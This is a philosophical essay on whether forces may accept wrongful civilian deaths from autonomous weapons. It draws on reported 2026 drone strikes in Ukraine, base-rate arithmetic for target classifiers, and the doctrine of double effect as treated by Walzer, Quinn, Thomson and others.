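# The ethics of accepting wrongful deaths when a machine makes the decision to kill

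## What an accepted rate of wrongful killing is

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Any such weapon will sometimes kill people who should not have died. The force that deploys it knows this beforehand and, if it has tested the weapon well, knows roughly how often it will happen. The ethics of accepting these deaths is a branch of the ethics of war. It concerns whether a force may go ahead with that knowledge, how rare the deaths must be, and whether it matters that a machine selected the target instead of a soldier. Armies accepted deaths by mistake long before they had computers, so much of the argument draws on older thinking about side effects, rights and risk. Reported cases in which a machine selected the target are few and recent.

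### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

On the evening of 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than twenty kilometres from the front line, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. An investigation published seven weeks later by *The New York Times* concluded that nobody was steering the drone and that its software had chosen what to hit.

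Nobody disputes that the strike happened. The regional administration announced it at once, reporting two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026); the death toll later rose to three. The claim that the drone acted autonomously rests on the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, lists their evidence. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object the system had learned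 to recognise. According to their reconstruction, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and near the end of the flight the software picks the exact object to strike, probably a propane tank.

The evidence varies in strength. A missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route, as *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, points out. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product, but that doesn't establish what the module did. The code is the best evidence, but the interpretation of it comes from one party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not mention the wreckage of the fatal one. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International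 Studies in Washington, said that if the findings are confirmed, the attack is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The drone was probably autonomous, but this has not been proven.

The evidence for an earlier case is much weaker. In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported, in an article listed on the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), that a Ukrainian unit had tested autonomous drones on Russian soldiers two years earlier. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company. According to the retelling in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, on the Ukrainian site Главком, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator" mode to destroy whatever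 their recognition software detected. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. No footage of the attack exists. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and Ukraine's official policy forbids the use of AI in the last stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy may well be telling the truth, but most of the evidence is his own account, and he has a commercial interest in drones.

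### Three ways in which civilians die

A count of dead civilians combines deaths with different causes. In a *misidentification*, a person attacks a civilian they mistake for a combatant, or a machine attacks a civilian it has wrongly classified as one. In a *collateral killing*, the attacker aims at something else and foresees that civilians will die as a side effect. In a *malfunction*, the weapon does not do what its users set it to do, and a civilian dies as a result.

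According to the Ukrainian reconstruction, a malfunction caused the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and blew up short of its target. The law scholar Luke Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, likewise describes a miscalculated flight path, and adds that the three victims were running for shelter. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software mistook any of them for a soldier. According to the first official announcement, however, the drone hit the grounds of the station itself. If that was right, the weapon came closer to working as intended, and the deaths look more like collateral killings.

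Moffett's essay also includes contrasting cases. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the targeting data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound from which it had separated years before. This was also misidentification, though of a building rather than a face. Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza, could lead to two kinds of death in a single strike. If the database wrongly listed a man as a militant and a strike killed him, he died by misidentification. The deaths of people beside him were collateral killings, and intelligence sources said that the army tolerated significant numbers of those when the target was a senior militant.

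Malfunctions raise a question of acceptance even though they are accidents, because anyone who launches hundreds of drones can foresee that some will hit a wall, though not which ones. Suppose a weapon wrongly kills one person in every 1,000 attacks, and a commander authorises 5,000 attacks. Any single attack will almost certainly kill no one wrongly, but the commander should expect about five wrongful deaths over the whole campaign. If the attacks are independent of one another, the chance of no such deaths is below one per cent. To accept a rate of wrongful killing is to authorise the campaign while practically certain that wrongful deaths will occur, without wanting them or knowing who will die. The same applies to deaths from misidentifications, which are also predictable over many attacks even though no one foresees the individual errors.

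### Wronging a person and acting wrongly

Whether a death belongs in the count depends on who died. In the ethics of war, a person is *liable to be killed* when he or she has lost the right not to be killed, for example by posing an unjust threat to others. Killing such a person does not wrong him or her. For simplicity, "liable" will cover combatants here and leave out civilians, though both halves of this are disputed. The philosopher Jeff McMahan and others deny that soldiers who fight for a just cause lose any rights by doing so, and some civilians may contribute enough to an unjust war to lose theirs. Even on the simple version, a soldier who has surrendered is not liable, because he no longer poses a threat. If the drones near Bakhmut really destroyed whatever they recognised in the area, a soldier trying to surrender would have been as likely to be killed as any other.

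A *wrongful killing* is the killing of someone who is not liable. The phrase is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confused argument. "Wrongful" may mean that the victim was wronged, because he or she had a claim against being killed that was not honoured. It may also mean that the act was wrong all things considered, so that whoever did it should have done something else. An act can wrong the victim without being wrong all things considered. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms, someone who fails to honour a right *infringes* it, and also *violates* it if he or she ought to have honoured it.

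A well-known example from Joel Feinberg shows why it is useful to distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Few people think the hiker should have frozen instead. Yet the hiker owes the owner something afterwards, at least payment, which would be hard to explain if the emergency had cancelled the owner's rights. So the hiker infringed those rights without violating them.

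From here on, "wrongful killing" has only its first meaning, that the victim had a right to life and someone failed to honour it. The definition leaves open whether the force that accepted the risk also acted wrongly, because that is the question at issue. If "wrongful" also meant "impermissible", asking whether one may accept wrongful deaths would be asking whether one may do what one may not do. The distinction allows for justified wrongful killings but does not show that there are any. The loss of lives is much harder to justify than the loss of furniture. A cabin owner can get new chairs, but no payment can compensate the dead, and some philosophers doubt that military advantage could ever justify infringing a bystander's right to life.

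Zaporizhzhia is a poor test of that, although it is the best-documented case. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. If he is right, the operators should not have sent the drone to a petrol station at all, and the three deaths violated the victims' rights whether software, a pilot or a timer chose the exact point of impact. The harder ethical case is a force that attacks only legitimate targets, tests its weapons carefully, and still knows that every thousand strikes will wrongfully kill a few people.

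### A person decides, a person approves, a machine decides

Machines have long assisted in killing, and the word "autonomous" covers more than people tend to imagine. The US Department of Defense applies it to a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a philosophical study of the competing definitions, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and note that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it. They also note that it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines. The British defence ministry until recently used a narrower definition, which reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood suspect this definition had a political purpose, since it allowed Britain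 to declare that it had no autonomous weapons.

In the broad sense, which is the useful one for the ethical question, a machine *decides* to kill when its output determines which target is hit and no person picks or confirms that target after launch. The machine need not deliberate, understand or intend anything. In a second arrangement, a person decides and the machine at most helps carry out the decision. Most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine have worked this way. As Meduza explains, an operator chooses the target and machine vision locks on to it for the final approach. In a third, a machine proposes a target and a person approves it. Lavender fits here to the extent that officers approved the names it produced, as does the American practice that Small Wars Journal describes, in which AI may detect or rank targets but a human makes the final decision.

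The line between a person's decision and a machine's is not sharp. A person who approves a long list at a few seconds per name adds little to what the machine has done. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even when a supervisor can override it, so a strike may go ahead because the supervisor did not step in. People always decide something, even when the machine is as autonomous as the definition allows. In Zaporizhzhia, if the reconstruction is correct, operators chose the place and the type of object, and software chose one object at that place. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they "selected a target category, not a victim". Near Bakhmut, the people in charge chose an area and a moment but left the software to choose which human beings in that area would die, which is a larger decision to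 hand over. Someone who objects to machines deciding should therefore say which of these choices has to stay with a person.

A weapon meant for objects can also kill people. In 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts defined *lethal* autonomous weapons as those capable of attacking "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this is too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town. That may be a defect in a treaty definition, but a count of wrongful deaths has to include people killed by weapons aimed at objects. A drone looking for propane tanks, for example, killed three people who had nothing to do with its target. Other developers target people directly. A team in Russia, which the AI company Anthropic caught using its Claude models, built drone software that could select targets in the category "person" and order detonation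 without human confirmation, according to CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone*. The team had sorted its training footage into "enemy" and "friendly". A system with only those two labels cannot classify a civilian correctly, because a civilian is neither.

### Error rates and what they divide by

An error rate is the number of wrongful killings divided by some total. Reports and advertisements tend to give the percentage without the total, which makes the figure meaningless.

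The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show how much the choice of denominator affects the rate. Three people died wrongfully, or about one for every two drones in the group of about six. The rate per drone launched since the trials began in May is lower, but it can't be calculated because the published accounts give no total. The rate per resident of the city is tiny. The rate also depends on what is counted in the numerator. If the software had already recognised a propane tank when the drone hit the wall, a test of the classifier alone would count that flight as a success.

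In the Bakhmut report, ten drones attacked and no civilian is known to have died, but this does not provide a better number. A weapon that wrongly killed in one attack out of five would still get through ten independent attacks without a wrongful death about one time in nine. The drones also searched a stretch of front line from which civilians may well have fled, and where there are no civilians, even a weapon that cannot distinguish them from soldiers will kill none.

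An accuracy figure is most misleading where combatants are rare. In a town of 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians, a classifier that is right about 99 per cent of each group would correctly flag 99 combatants and wrongly flag 99 civilians, one per cent of the 9,900. A manufacturer could truthfully call this system 99 per cent accurate, but a force that attacked everyone it flagged would kill one civilian for every combatant.

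No fault in the classifier produces this result. It follows from the *base rate*, the share of combatants in the population that the system scans. Let *p* be that share, *s* the proportion of combatants that the system flags, and *f* the proportion of civilians that it flags by mistake. The share of civilians among those flagged is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

With *s* at 99 per cent and *f* at one per cent throughout, the same classifier gives these results in four populations of 10,000:

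| Combatants present | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

A test on a range where half the dummies represent soldiers would therefore be almost useless for predicting how the weapon will do in a city. For civilians to make up only one in a hundred of those flagged in the original town, the classifier could wrongly flag just one of the 9,900 civilians, instead of 99. The example makes the machine look better than it may be by assuming that errors fall at random, when a real system may keep making the same mistake about the same sort of person, such as men who carry tools. But it also makes the machine look worse by assuming that a force would scan everybody and attack on the flag alone. A careful force would first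 narrow the search with other intelligence, which would raise the base rate.

A civilian in the town has reason to care about the one per cent, her chance of being falsely flagged. Whoever must decide about the next flagged person has reason to care about the one in two chance that the flag is false. The number of wrongful deaths also depends on how often the force attacks, so a force with a lower error rate can wrongfully kill more people. Moffett reports that an American system, Maven, has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. If a force struck 1,000 targets a day and one in a hundred was wrong, it would make ten wrongful attacks daily. A force that erred twice as often but struck only 100 targets a day would make two.

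### Dividing the question

A person who thinks no rate of wrongful killing is acceptable is objecting to war itself, since forces made up entirely of humans also kill the wrong people and know that they will. Accepting some rate requires an explanation of why such deaths are permissible, one that covers misidentifications and malfunctions as well as side effects.

If some rate of wrongful killing is acceptable, one must specify the rate and the total it is measured against. This includes setting what Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system must reach. It also includes asking who bears the risk, because the average can be low even when people in one district face a high chance of death.

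Whether it matters who or what decides is a separate question. It can be isolated by comparing a human unit and an autonomous weapon with the same rate of wrongful killing, over the same total, and with the same distribution of risk across the same people. Someone who still objects to the weapon is objecting to something other than its errors. They may believe that no machine should decide whether a human being dies, or that using one opens a responsibility gap, a death for which no person can properly answer. The complaints that machines err too much, that their errors fall unfairly and that they should not decide at any error rate therefore need different evidence. Better sensors could resolve the complaint about the number of errors, but they would have no bearing on whether a person should make the choice.

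## Whether double effect covers killing by mistake

Armies have long gone to war knowing that they will kill civilians, and the usual moral defence of this is the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that they may not cause on purpose. Philosophers mostly use it to explain why a bomber may destroy an arms factory even though the attack will kill people who live next door. Such deaths are called collateral killings. A civilian killed by misidentification differs because the soldier or weapon attacked her rather than something beside her. It is unclear whether the doctrine can justify her death too.

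### The conditions and the two bombers

The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas. In the thirteenth century he argued that someone who kills an attacker in self-defence may act lawfully, because he intends to save his own life and the attacker's death lies outside that intention. Later Catholic writers worked the idea up into a test. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one may perform an act with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

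1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard illustration compares a tactical bomber with a terror bomber, each of whom knows that his bombs will kill twenty civilians. The tactical bomber attacks an arms factory, which is a legitimate target in war, and the twenty live beside it. He aims to destroy the factory, and the deaths do not help stop production, so his raid would still succeed if all twenty survived. The terror bomber attacks the twenty to break the enemy's morale. He fails the second and third conditions because the deaths are his means, and his raid would achieve nothing if everyone survived. Many people conclude that the tactical raid may be permissible and the terror raid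 is not, although both kill the same number of people. Moschella's (2023) defence of the doctrine, *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, opens with the same contrast.

The law of armed conflict makes a similar distinction. It allows an attack on a military objective unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. As the Lieber Institute's *Collateral Damage and Innocent Bystanders in War* explains, this rule implicitly authorises attackers to kill some civilians knowingly but none intentionally. Agreement between the law and the doctrine doesn't prove that either is right. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, challenges the common view that double effect morally justifies the legal rule.

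Even the doctrine's defenders don't think it is enough that a death was unintended. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may want only to stop the pain, but the fourth condition rules this out because relieving the pain does not justify the patient's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on any plausible account, the person must also try to keep the harm small and look for less harmful ways to reach the same end.

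An old difficulty with the doctrine of double effect is how finely someone may describe what he intends. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need his victims to be dead, only to seem dead until the war is over, so he might claim that he never intended their deaths. Philosophers usually answer that the deaths are too *close* to what he intended for him to disown them, but as Fischer, Ravizza and Copp observe in *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993), this notion of closeness is obscure. If it is stretched, it may also rule out some killing in self-defense, which was Aquinas's original case. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) imagines a person who can stop a lethal attacker only with a flame-thrower at close range. If the terror bomber intends to kill as a means of making people look dead, then this defender may have to admit that he intends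 to kill as a means of disabling his attacker.

### Walzer's second intention

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought that the four conditions excused soldiers too easily. His example comes from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War. Richards and a comrade were clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Because civilians were sheltering in some of the cellars, the two men shouted a warning before each throw. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She and her family had been too frightened to answer. The warnings put the soldiers at risk, since Germans in a cellar could have come out firing. The four conditions did not require them to take this risk, because clearing cellars was a legitimate act of war, the soldiers did not want to kill civilians,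 and over many cellars the military gain might well have outweighed the deaths.

Walzer nevertheless thought that Richards did only what one should expect of a soldier, so he added to the condition about intention. A soldier must aim at the acceptable effect and also try to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself". Walzer called this a double intention. Free French pilots, for example, flew low when bombing factories in occupied France, putting themselves in greater danger to hit the targets more precisely. To stop German production of heavy water at Vemork in Norway in 1943, British and Norwegian planners sent commandos, partly because an air raid would have endangered more civilians. By Walzer's account, thirty-four men died in a first, failed attempt. He limited the risk soldiers must accept to roughly the point where any more would doom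 the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

A force that relies on drones can't argue that more care would have endangered the attacker, because a drone has no life to lose. More care can still mean lost machines, slower operations and targets that get away. Take again the town with 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians, in which a classifier flags 99 of each. Suppose the same weapon has a stricter setting that flags 80 combatants and 10 civilians. A commander who keeps the looser setting kills 19 more combatants and 89 more civilians. Under Mangan's conditions, he might defend the looser setting by arguing that the whole operation is worth 99 civilian deaths. Under Walzer's, he must also explain why letting the 19 combatants go would be too harmful. He may be able to, because combatants who escape can kill his soldiers or other civilians, but saying that he didn't intend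 to hit the civilians doesn't explain it.

### Quinn's version

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to keep what is attractive in double effect without relying on closeness. He replaced the contrast between intended and foreseen harm with one between direct and indirect agency. In *direct agency*, a person harms others by deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement. In *indirect agency*, he either intends no such involvement for the victims, or what he intends for them does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber involves the civilians in an explosion because their involvement is useful to him, whether he wants them to be dead or only to appear dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the factory's neighbours and would be glad if they were away.

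Quinn thought that direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, not that it is always wrong. His reason was that someone who harms people in this way treats them as available for his purposes. *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Reibetanz 1998) quotes his phrase for this, that the victims are treated as existing "then and there" for those purposes. A collateral victim suffers the same physical harm, but the bomber does not treat her as available in this way.

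### A victim who was also the target

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Americans believed that the driver of a car was working for the Islamic State group, but he was an aid worker. According to Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, a Pentagon investigation found the strike to be an "honest mistake". The driver died because he was misidentified, and a defender of double effect who wants the doctrine to cover his death could argue as follows.

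1. Whether someone intends an act depends on how one describes it. The same movement of a finger can be intentional as "firing a missile" and unintentional as "waking the neighbours".
2. The relevant description is the one that figures in the person's reasons. Those who ordered the strike, if asked why, would have answered that they were killing an enemy fighter.
3. That the driver was a civilian played no part in their reasons. They did not believe it, and had they known it they would not have fired.
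4. So they did not intend to kill a civilian.
5. Double effect prohibits the intentional killing of civilians, and permits unintended killing if the remaining conditions hold.
6. So the driver's death may have been permissible on the same grounds as the deaths beside a bombed factory.

The first premise comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* describes how widely defenders of the doctrine rely on it. The premise is hard to do without. Oedipus intentionally killed a stranger at a crossroads, and the stranger was his father, but Oedipus did not intend to kill his father. The argument as far as the fourth step seems to me no weaker than this judgment about Oedipus.

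The trouble comes in the fifth and sixth steps, because "unintended" does not mean "side effect". Joseph Boyle, a defender of the doctrine whom Gould quotes, counts as side effects only those results that are neither the person's goals nor the means to them. The driver's death was the means by which the Americans hoped to stop an attack. Hence the reply on his behalf:

1. The attackers intended to kill the man in the car. They had picked him out, and his death was the point of the strike.
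2. That man was a civilian and not liable to be killed.
3. So there was a man who was not liable and whose death they intended as a means.
4. A right not to be killed belongs to a man, however others describe him.
5. So the strike infringed his right by aiming at him, which no one does to the neighbours of a factory.

Both arguments start from true premises. The attackers intended the driver's death, and he was a civilian, but they did not intend that a civilian should die. If he had survived the missile and they had still taken him for a fighter, they would probably have fired again, whereas a tactical bomber does not turn back to finish off a wounded neighbour. Gould quotes a definition by Alison Hills on which a person who intends something also monitors whether she has achieved it, and by that standard the driver was clearly a target. But if someone had told the attackers the truth before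 they acted, they would have called off the strike. The tactical bomber, who knew about the neighbours all along, would still go ahead. The attackers in Kabul were therefore less ready to kill civilians than the tactical bomber is, although they aimed at one.

The strike also lacked the good effect that is meant to compensate for the harm. A raid that kills a factory's neighbours also destroys the factory, which can be weighed against their deaths, but a strike on a misidentified civilian kills no combatant, so there is nothing to weigh. Suzanne Uniacke has extended double effect to gambles in which the good and bad outcomes exclude each other. Her example is a parent who throws a child from a burning building to save it, foreseeing that the fall may kill it instead. A shot at a doubtful target has the same structure, since it kills either a fighter or a civilian. But the Stanford Encyclopedia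 of Philosophy objects that the parent intends to impose a risk of death as the means of rescue, so double effect cannot be what makes the throw permissible. The better explanation is that the child would otherwise face certain death and stands to gain from the risk, whereas the driver in Kabul stood to gain nothing.

Quinn's version seems to condemn the attackers, since they deliberately involved the driver in an explosion to further their purpose, and he died of it. Quinn also wrote that his principle covers harm that a person brings about unintentionally. But his reason for the principle fits this case badly, because people who think they are stopping a bomber do not regard a civilian as available for their use. Fischer and colleagues found a related weakness with another example. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse. Sam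 drives off and dies in a collision with a drunken driver. Jack involved Sam in something for his own ends and harm came of it, but it would be odd to class him with the terror bomber. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) require that the person foresee the harm, which excludes Jack's case because he did not foresee Sam's death. This requirement does not settle misidentification, where the attacker foresees the death and is mistaken only about whether the victim had a right against it.

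Killing a civilian through misidentification is therefore neither an intentional killing of a civilian, in the sense that double effect prohibits, nor a side effect of the kind it permits. Whether the attacker may fire depends mainly on how good his evidence is, and the doctrine sets no standard of evidence. The doctrine fits malfunctions much better. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall by accident, neither a person nor the machine had selected the three people who died, and their deaths were a side effect of attacking the petrol station. The attack would still fail Mangan's first condition if the station was not a legitimate target.

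### From the single attack to the policy

A commander who deploys a weapon with a known error rate might expect five wrongful deaths in 5,000 attacks, but he does not know who will die and is not aiming at the driver of any particular car. Double effect seems to apply again if we judge his decision to deploy the weapon rather than each strike. Attacking combatants is a legitimate act of war. The commander intends to kill combatants, and the mistaken deaths do not help him succeed. He would do better with a perfect classifier. The campaign also has a good effect to weigh against the wrongful deaths, because it kills combatants even though the mistaken strikes do not.

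Walzer already made this move in his discussion of the cellars. If Richards had thrown his bombs, he would have killed the French family with no German soldier near them. Their deaths would have been mistakes, not collateral killings in the usual sense. Walzer could apply double effect to the case because he considered what would happen if Richards made it his general policy to bomb cellars without warning.

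Using a weapon that recognises people by probable matches does not amount to targeting civilians deliberately, even though such a weapon cannot work without some false matches. Deaths can be unavoidable without being useful to the person who causes them. The deaths beside the factory may be unavoidable too, and the bomber still has no use for them. Roderick Chisholm, whose view Gould summarises, gives a more precise account of the commander's state of mind. Let *p* be the outcome that the weapon hits everyone it flags, and *q* the outcome that it hits some civilians. The commander intends *p* and knows that *q* will come with it. According to Chisholm, he then intends the combination of *p* and *q*, but it does not follow that he intends *q*. Antony Duff would say that he brings about *p* despite *q*. The commander intends the civilian deaths only on a much broader usage, like that of the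 nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who counted every consequence foreseen as certain or probable as intended. On that usage the tactical bomber also intends the deaths he foresees, which removes the distinction between intending and foreseeing on which double effect rests.

If the argument from policy works, however, it may also justify killings that it should not. Suppose an officer orders his men to kill all 100 inhabitants of a village, ten of whom are guerrillas who cannot be told apart from the rest. He too could say that he intends only the deaths of the ten, that the other ninety deaths are of no use to him, and that he would spare the ninety if he could recognise them. Hardly anyone would accept that the ninety died as a side effect. Yet his order covers a group that he knows to include civilians, and so does an order to strike whomever the weapon flags. If the two orders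 differ only in the share of civilians, which is ninety per cent in one group and a tenth of one per cent in the other, then the moral difference between them depends mostly on that share and very little on intention.

The two cases also differ in that the classifier at least sorts people. Each person it flags is more likely to be a combatant than a villager chosen at random, and a commander who has worked to improve the sorting can claim something like Walzer's second intention. The officer has made no such effort. This difference is real but a matter of degree, and it helps a careless force much less than a careful one. It also suggests a limit on the argument from policy, which is that justifying a policy does not justify every attack made under it, because an attack on one person needs reasons that concern that person. Similarly, a hospital's good overall record does not justify each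 of its operations.

A force that defends its error rate as a harm it foresaw and weighed cannot then describe each death as an accident that nobody could have expected. Talbert and Wolfendale cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that the number of civilians killed by American forces rose and fell as their rules of engagement changed. Whoever writes the rules therefore has some control over how many civilians die. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care*, divides collateral damage into negligent, oblivious, knowing and reckless kinds. These labels are more informative than "unintended", and several might apply to one death. For example, a soldier who trusted the screen may have been oblivious to an error that his general knew about from the test report.

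### Whose intention counts when the weapon has none

When soldiers do the killing, both they and their general have intentions. The general foresees mistakes without aiming at anyone, while a soldier who kills by mistake aims at someone under a false belief. An autonomous weapon replaces the soldier and has a target but no intention. If only the intention of whatever selects the target mattered, every death the weapon caused would count as unintended, even if it had been set to attack schools. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, describes the general problem that our ordinary principles about harming rely on rights and duties, which artificial agents lack. Applying double effect here therefore requires examining the intentions of the people who designed, configured and launched the weapon.

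Operators reveal their intentions by the category of target they choose. The operators in Zaporizhzhia reportedly chose a kind of object, so any intention they had concerned objects. Someone who sets a weapon to attack whatever it recognises as a person, in a town full of civilians, intends to kill people regardless of whether they are liable to be killed. He cannot excuse the civilian deaths as misidentifications, because the weapon correctly identified the civilians as people.

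Most cases will lie between these. No sensor detects liability itself, so designers use signs of it, such as a uniform, a vehicle or a long object in a man's hands. Suppose a weapon attacks men who carry long objects, and it kills a farmer with a hoe. It detected the sign correctly, and the people who chose the sign knew that some farmers would match it. The defence of the Kabul strike depended on the third premise, that the attackers falsely believed the driver was a fighter and would otherwise have held their fire. Nobody has a false belief about the farmer, because nobody has any belief about him, and the people in charge correctly believe that the weapon will hit some men like him. They can still argue that his death was a side effect of their policy, but they no longer have the excuse of a soldier who honestly mistook a civilian for a fighter.

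That makes autonomous weapons harder to defend in one respect than soldiers with the same error rate. How much harder depends on how much one thinks the soldier's belief matters. The belief doesn't help the victim, and it hardly excuses the soldier if he formed it carelessly. But if he formed it carefully, at least one person considered the victim and found what looked like a reason to kill him. Whether the victim was owed that consideration is a question about respect, which error rates do not settle. Thomas Nagel addresses this question in his account of hostility between persons.

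### Whether intention bears on permissibility at all

Some philosophers think this search for intentions is a mistake. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who wants to know whether he may. She thought it would be absurd to reply that it depends on what he would be intending. He needs to consider the factory, the hospital and the likely results, and looking into his own mind will not help him. T. M. Scanlon developed the point by separating whether an act is permissible from the quality of the reasoning behind it. On his view, a bad intention can show what was wrong with how somebody decided, but it does not make a permissible act impermissible. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers this framework, which treats permissibility, meaning and blame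 separately, a workable alternative to the doctrine. Sušnik (2020), in *Intentions, Collateral Damage and Indifference to Human Life*, likewise denies that permissibility can adequately capture the moral difference between terrorism and war.

If the objection is right that permissibility never depends on intention, it does not matter that an autonomous weapon has none. But the objection would also remove the main reason for thinking that collateral deaths are easier to justify than other deaths, so another reason would be needed. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm (2004) rejects both uses of the doctrine. She describes cases in which even terror-bombing would be permissible, and she denies that lack of intent adequately justifies the unintended deaths of noncombatants.

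Defenders answer that Thomson and Scanlon misunderstand what the doctrine evaluates. Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that it applies to plans of action, not to anyone's character or feelings, so a terror bomber's plan is impermissible even if he grieves over what he is doing. On this reading, the doctrine can still give the pilot useful advice, which is that he may carry out a plan to destroy the factory but not a plan to kill the children. The two plans would lead him to act differently if circumstances changed. For example, if the hospital moved overnight, a pilot who planned to kill the children would bomb the new location.

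The reply is more persuasive for autonomous weapons than for pilots, because others can inspect a weapon's plan. Its settings include the categories it may attack, the signs it relies on, and what it does when a target survives. An investigator can find out whether a mission ends when the factory burns or when the people stop moving, without guessing at a state of mind. Still, the reply doesn't fully meet Thomson's objection. If two plans led to exactly the same bombs on the same town, with no prospect of any change, it would still be hard to explain to the dead civilians' families why one raid was permissible and the other was not.

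### How many deaths are proportionate

If double effect survives these objections, and the errors of a well-tested weapon count as side effects of the policy of using it, then whether the policy is permissible depends on the fourth condition. Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre regard this condition as too vague to decide anything, since it requires only that the reason be good enough. They argue that once someone explains what makes a reason good enough in a particular kind of case, that explanation alone justifies the act and the doctrine adds nothing. Catholic writers have tried to be more specific. Peter Cataldo lists five things to assess, including how bad the effect is, how certain it is and how closely it depends on the act, but none of the five gives a number.

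It is even unclear which quantities a commander should compare. In the town with 9,900 civilians, the looser setting kills one civilian for each combatant overall. Compared with the stricter setting, it kills between four and five additional civilians for each additional combatant. Someone who thinks that one for one is tolerable may think that nearly five for one is not, and the fourth condition does not determine which comparison to make, or whether to assess a single strike, a month or a war. Over a short enough period, the next mistaken strike has no benefit to outweigh the deaths it causes.

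Walzer considered whether civilians might have a right not to be exposed to a three-in-ten chance of death but no such right against a one-in-ten chance, and declined to fix a figure. He thought the permissible risk varies with the target, the urgency and the available technology, so he preferred to say that civilians have a right to "due care". McMahan, in a later discussion of how soldiers and civilians should share risk, sees no advantage in a precise formula, because nobody knows the relevant probabilities even approximately. Tests of autonomous weapons may partly change that by supplying better estimates of how many civilians will die, at least for places that resemble the test range, but those estimates would not settle how many deaths are permissible.

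The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that double effect, even with proportionality included, is not enough to make a bombardment permissible. The philosophers' familiar example of the tactical bomber also leaves out some duties, such as the duty to warn. Customary law requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Victims of misidentification are even harder to warn, since the attacker does not know who they are.

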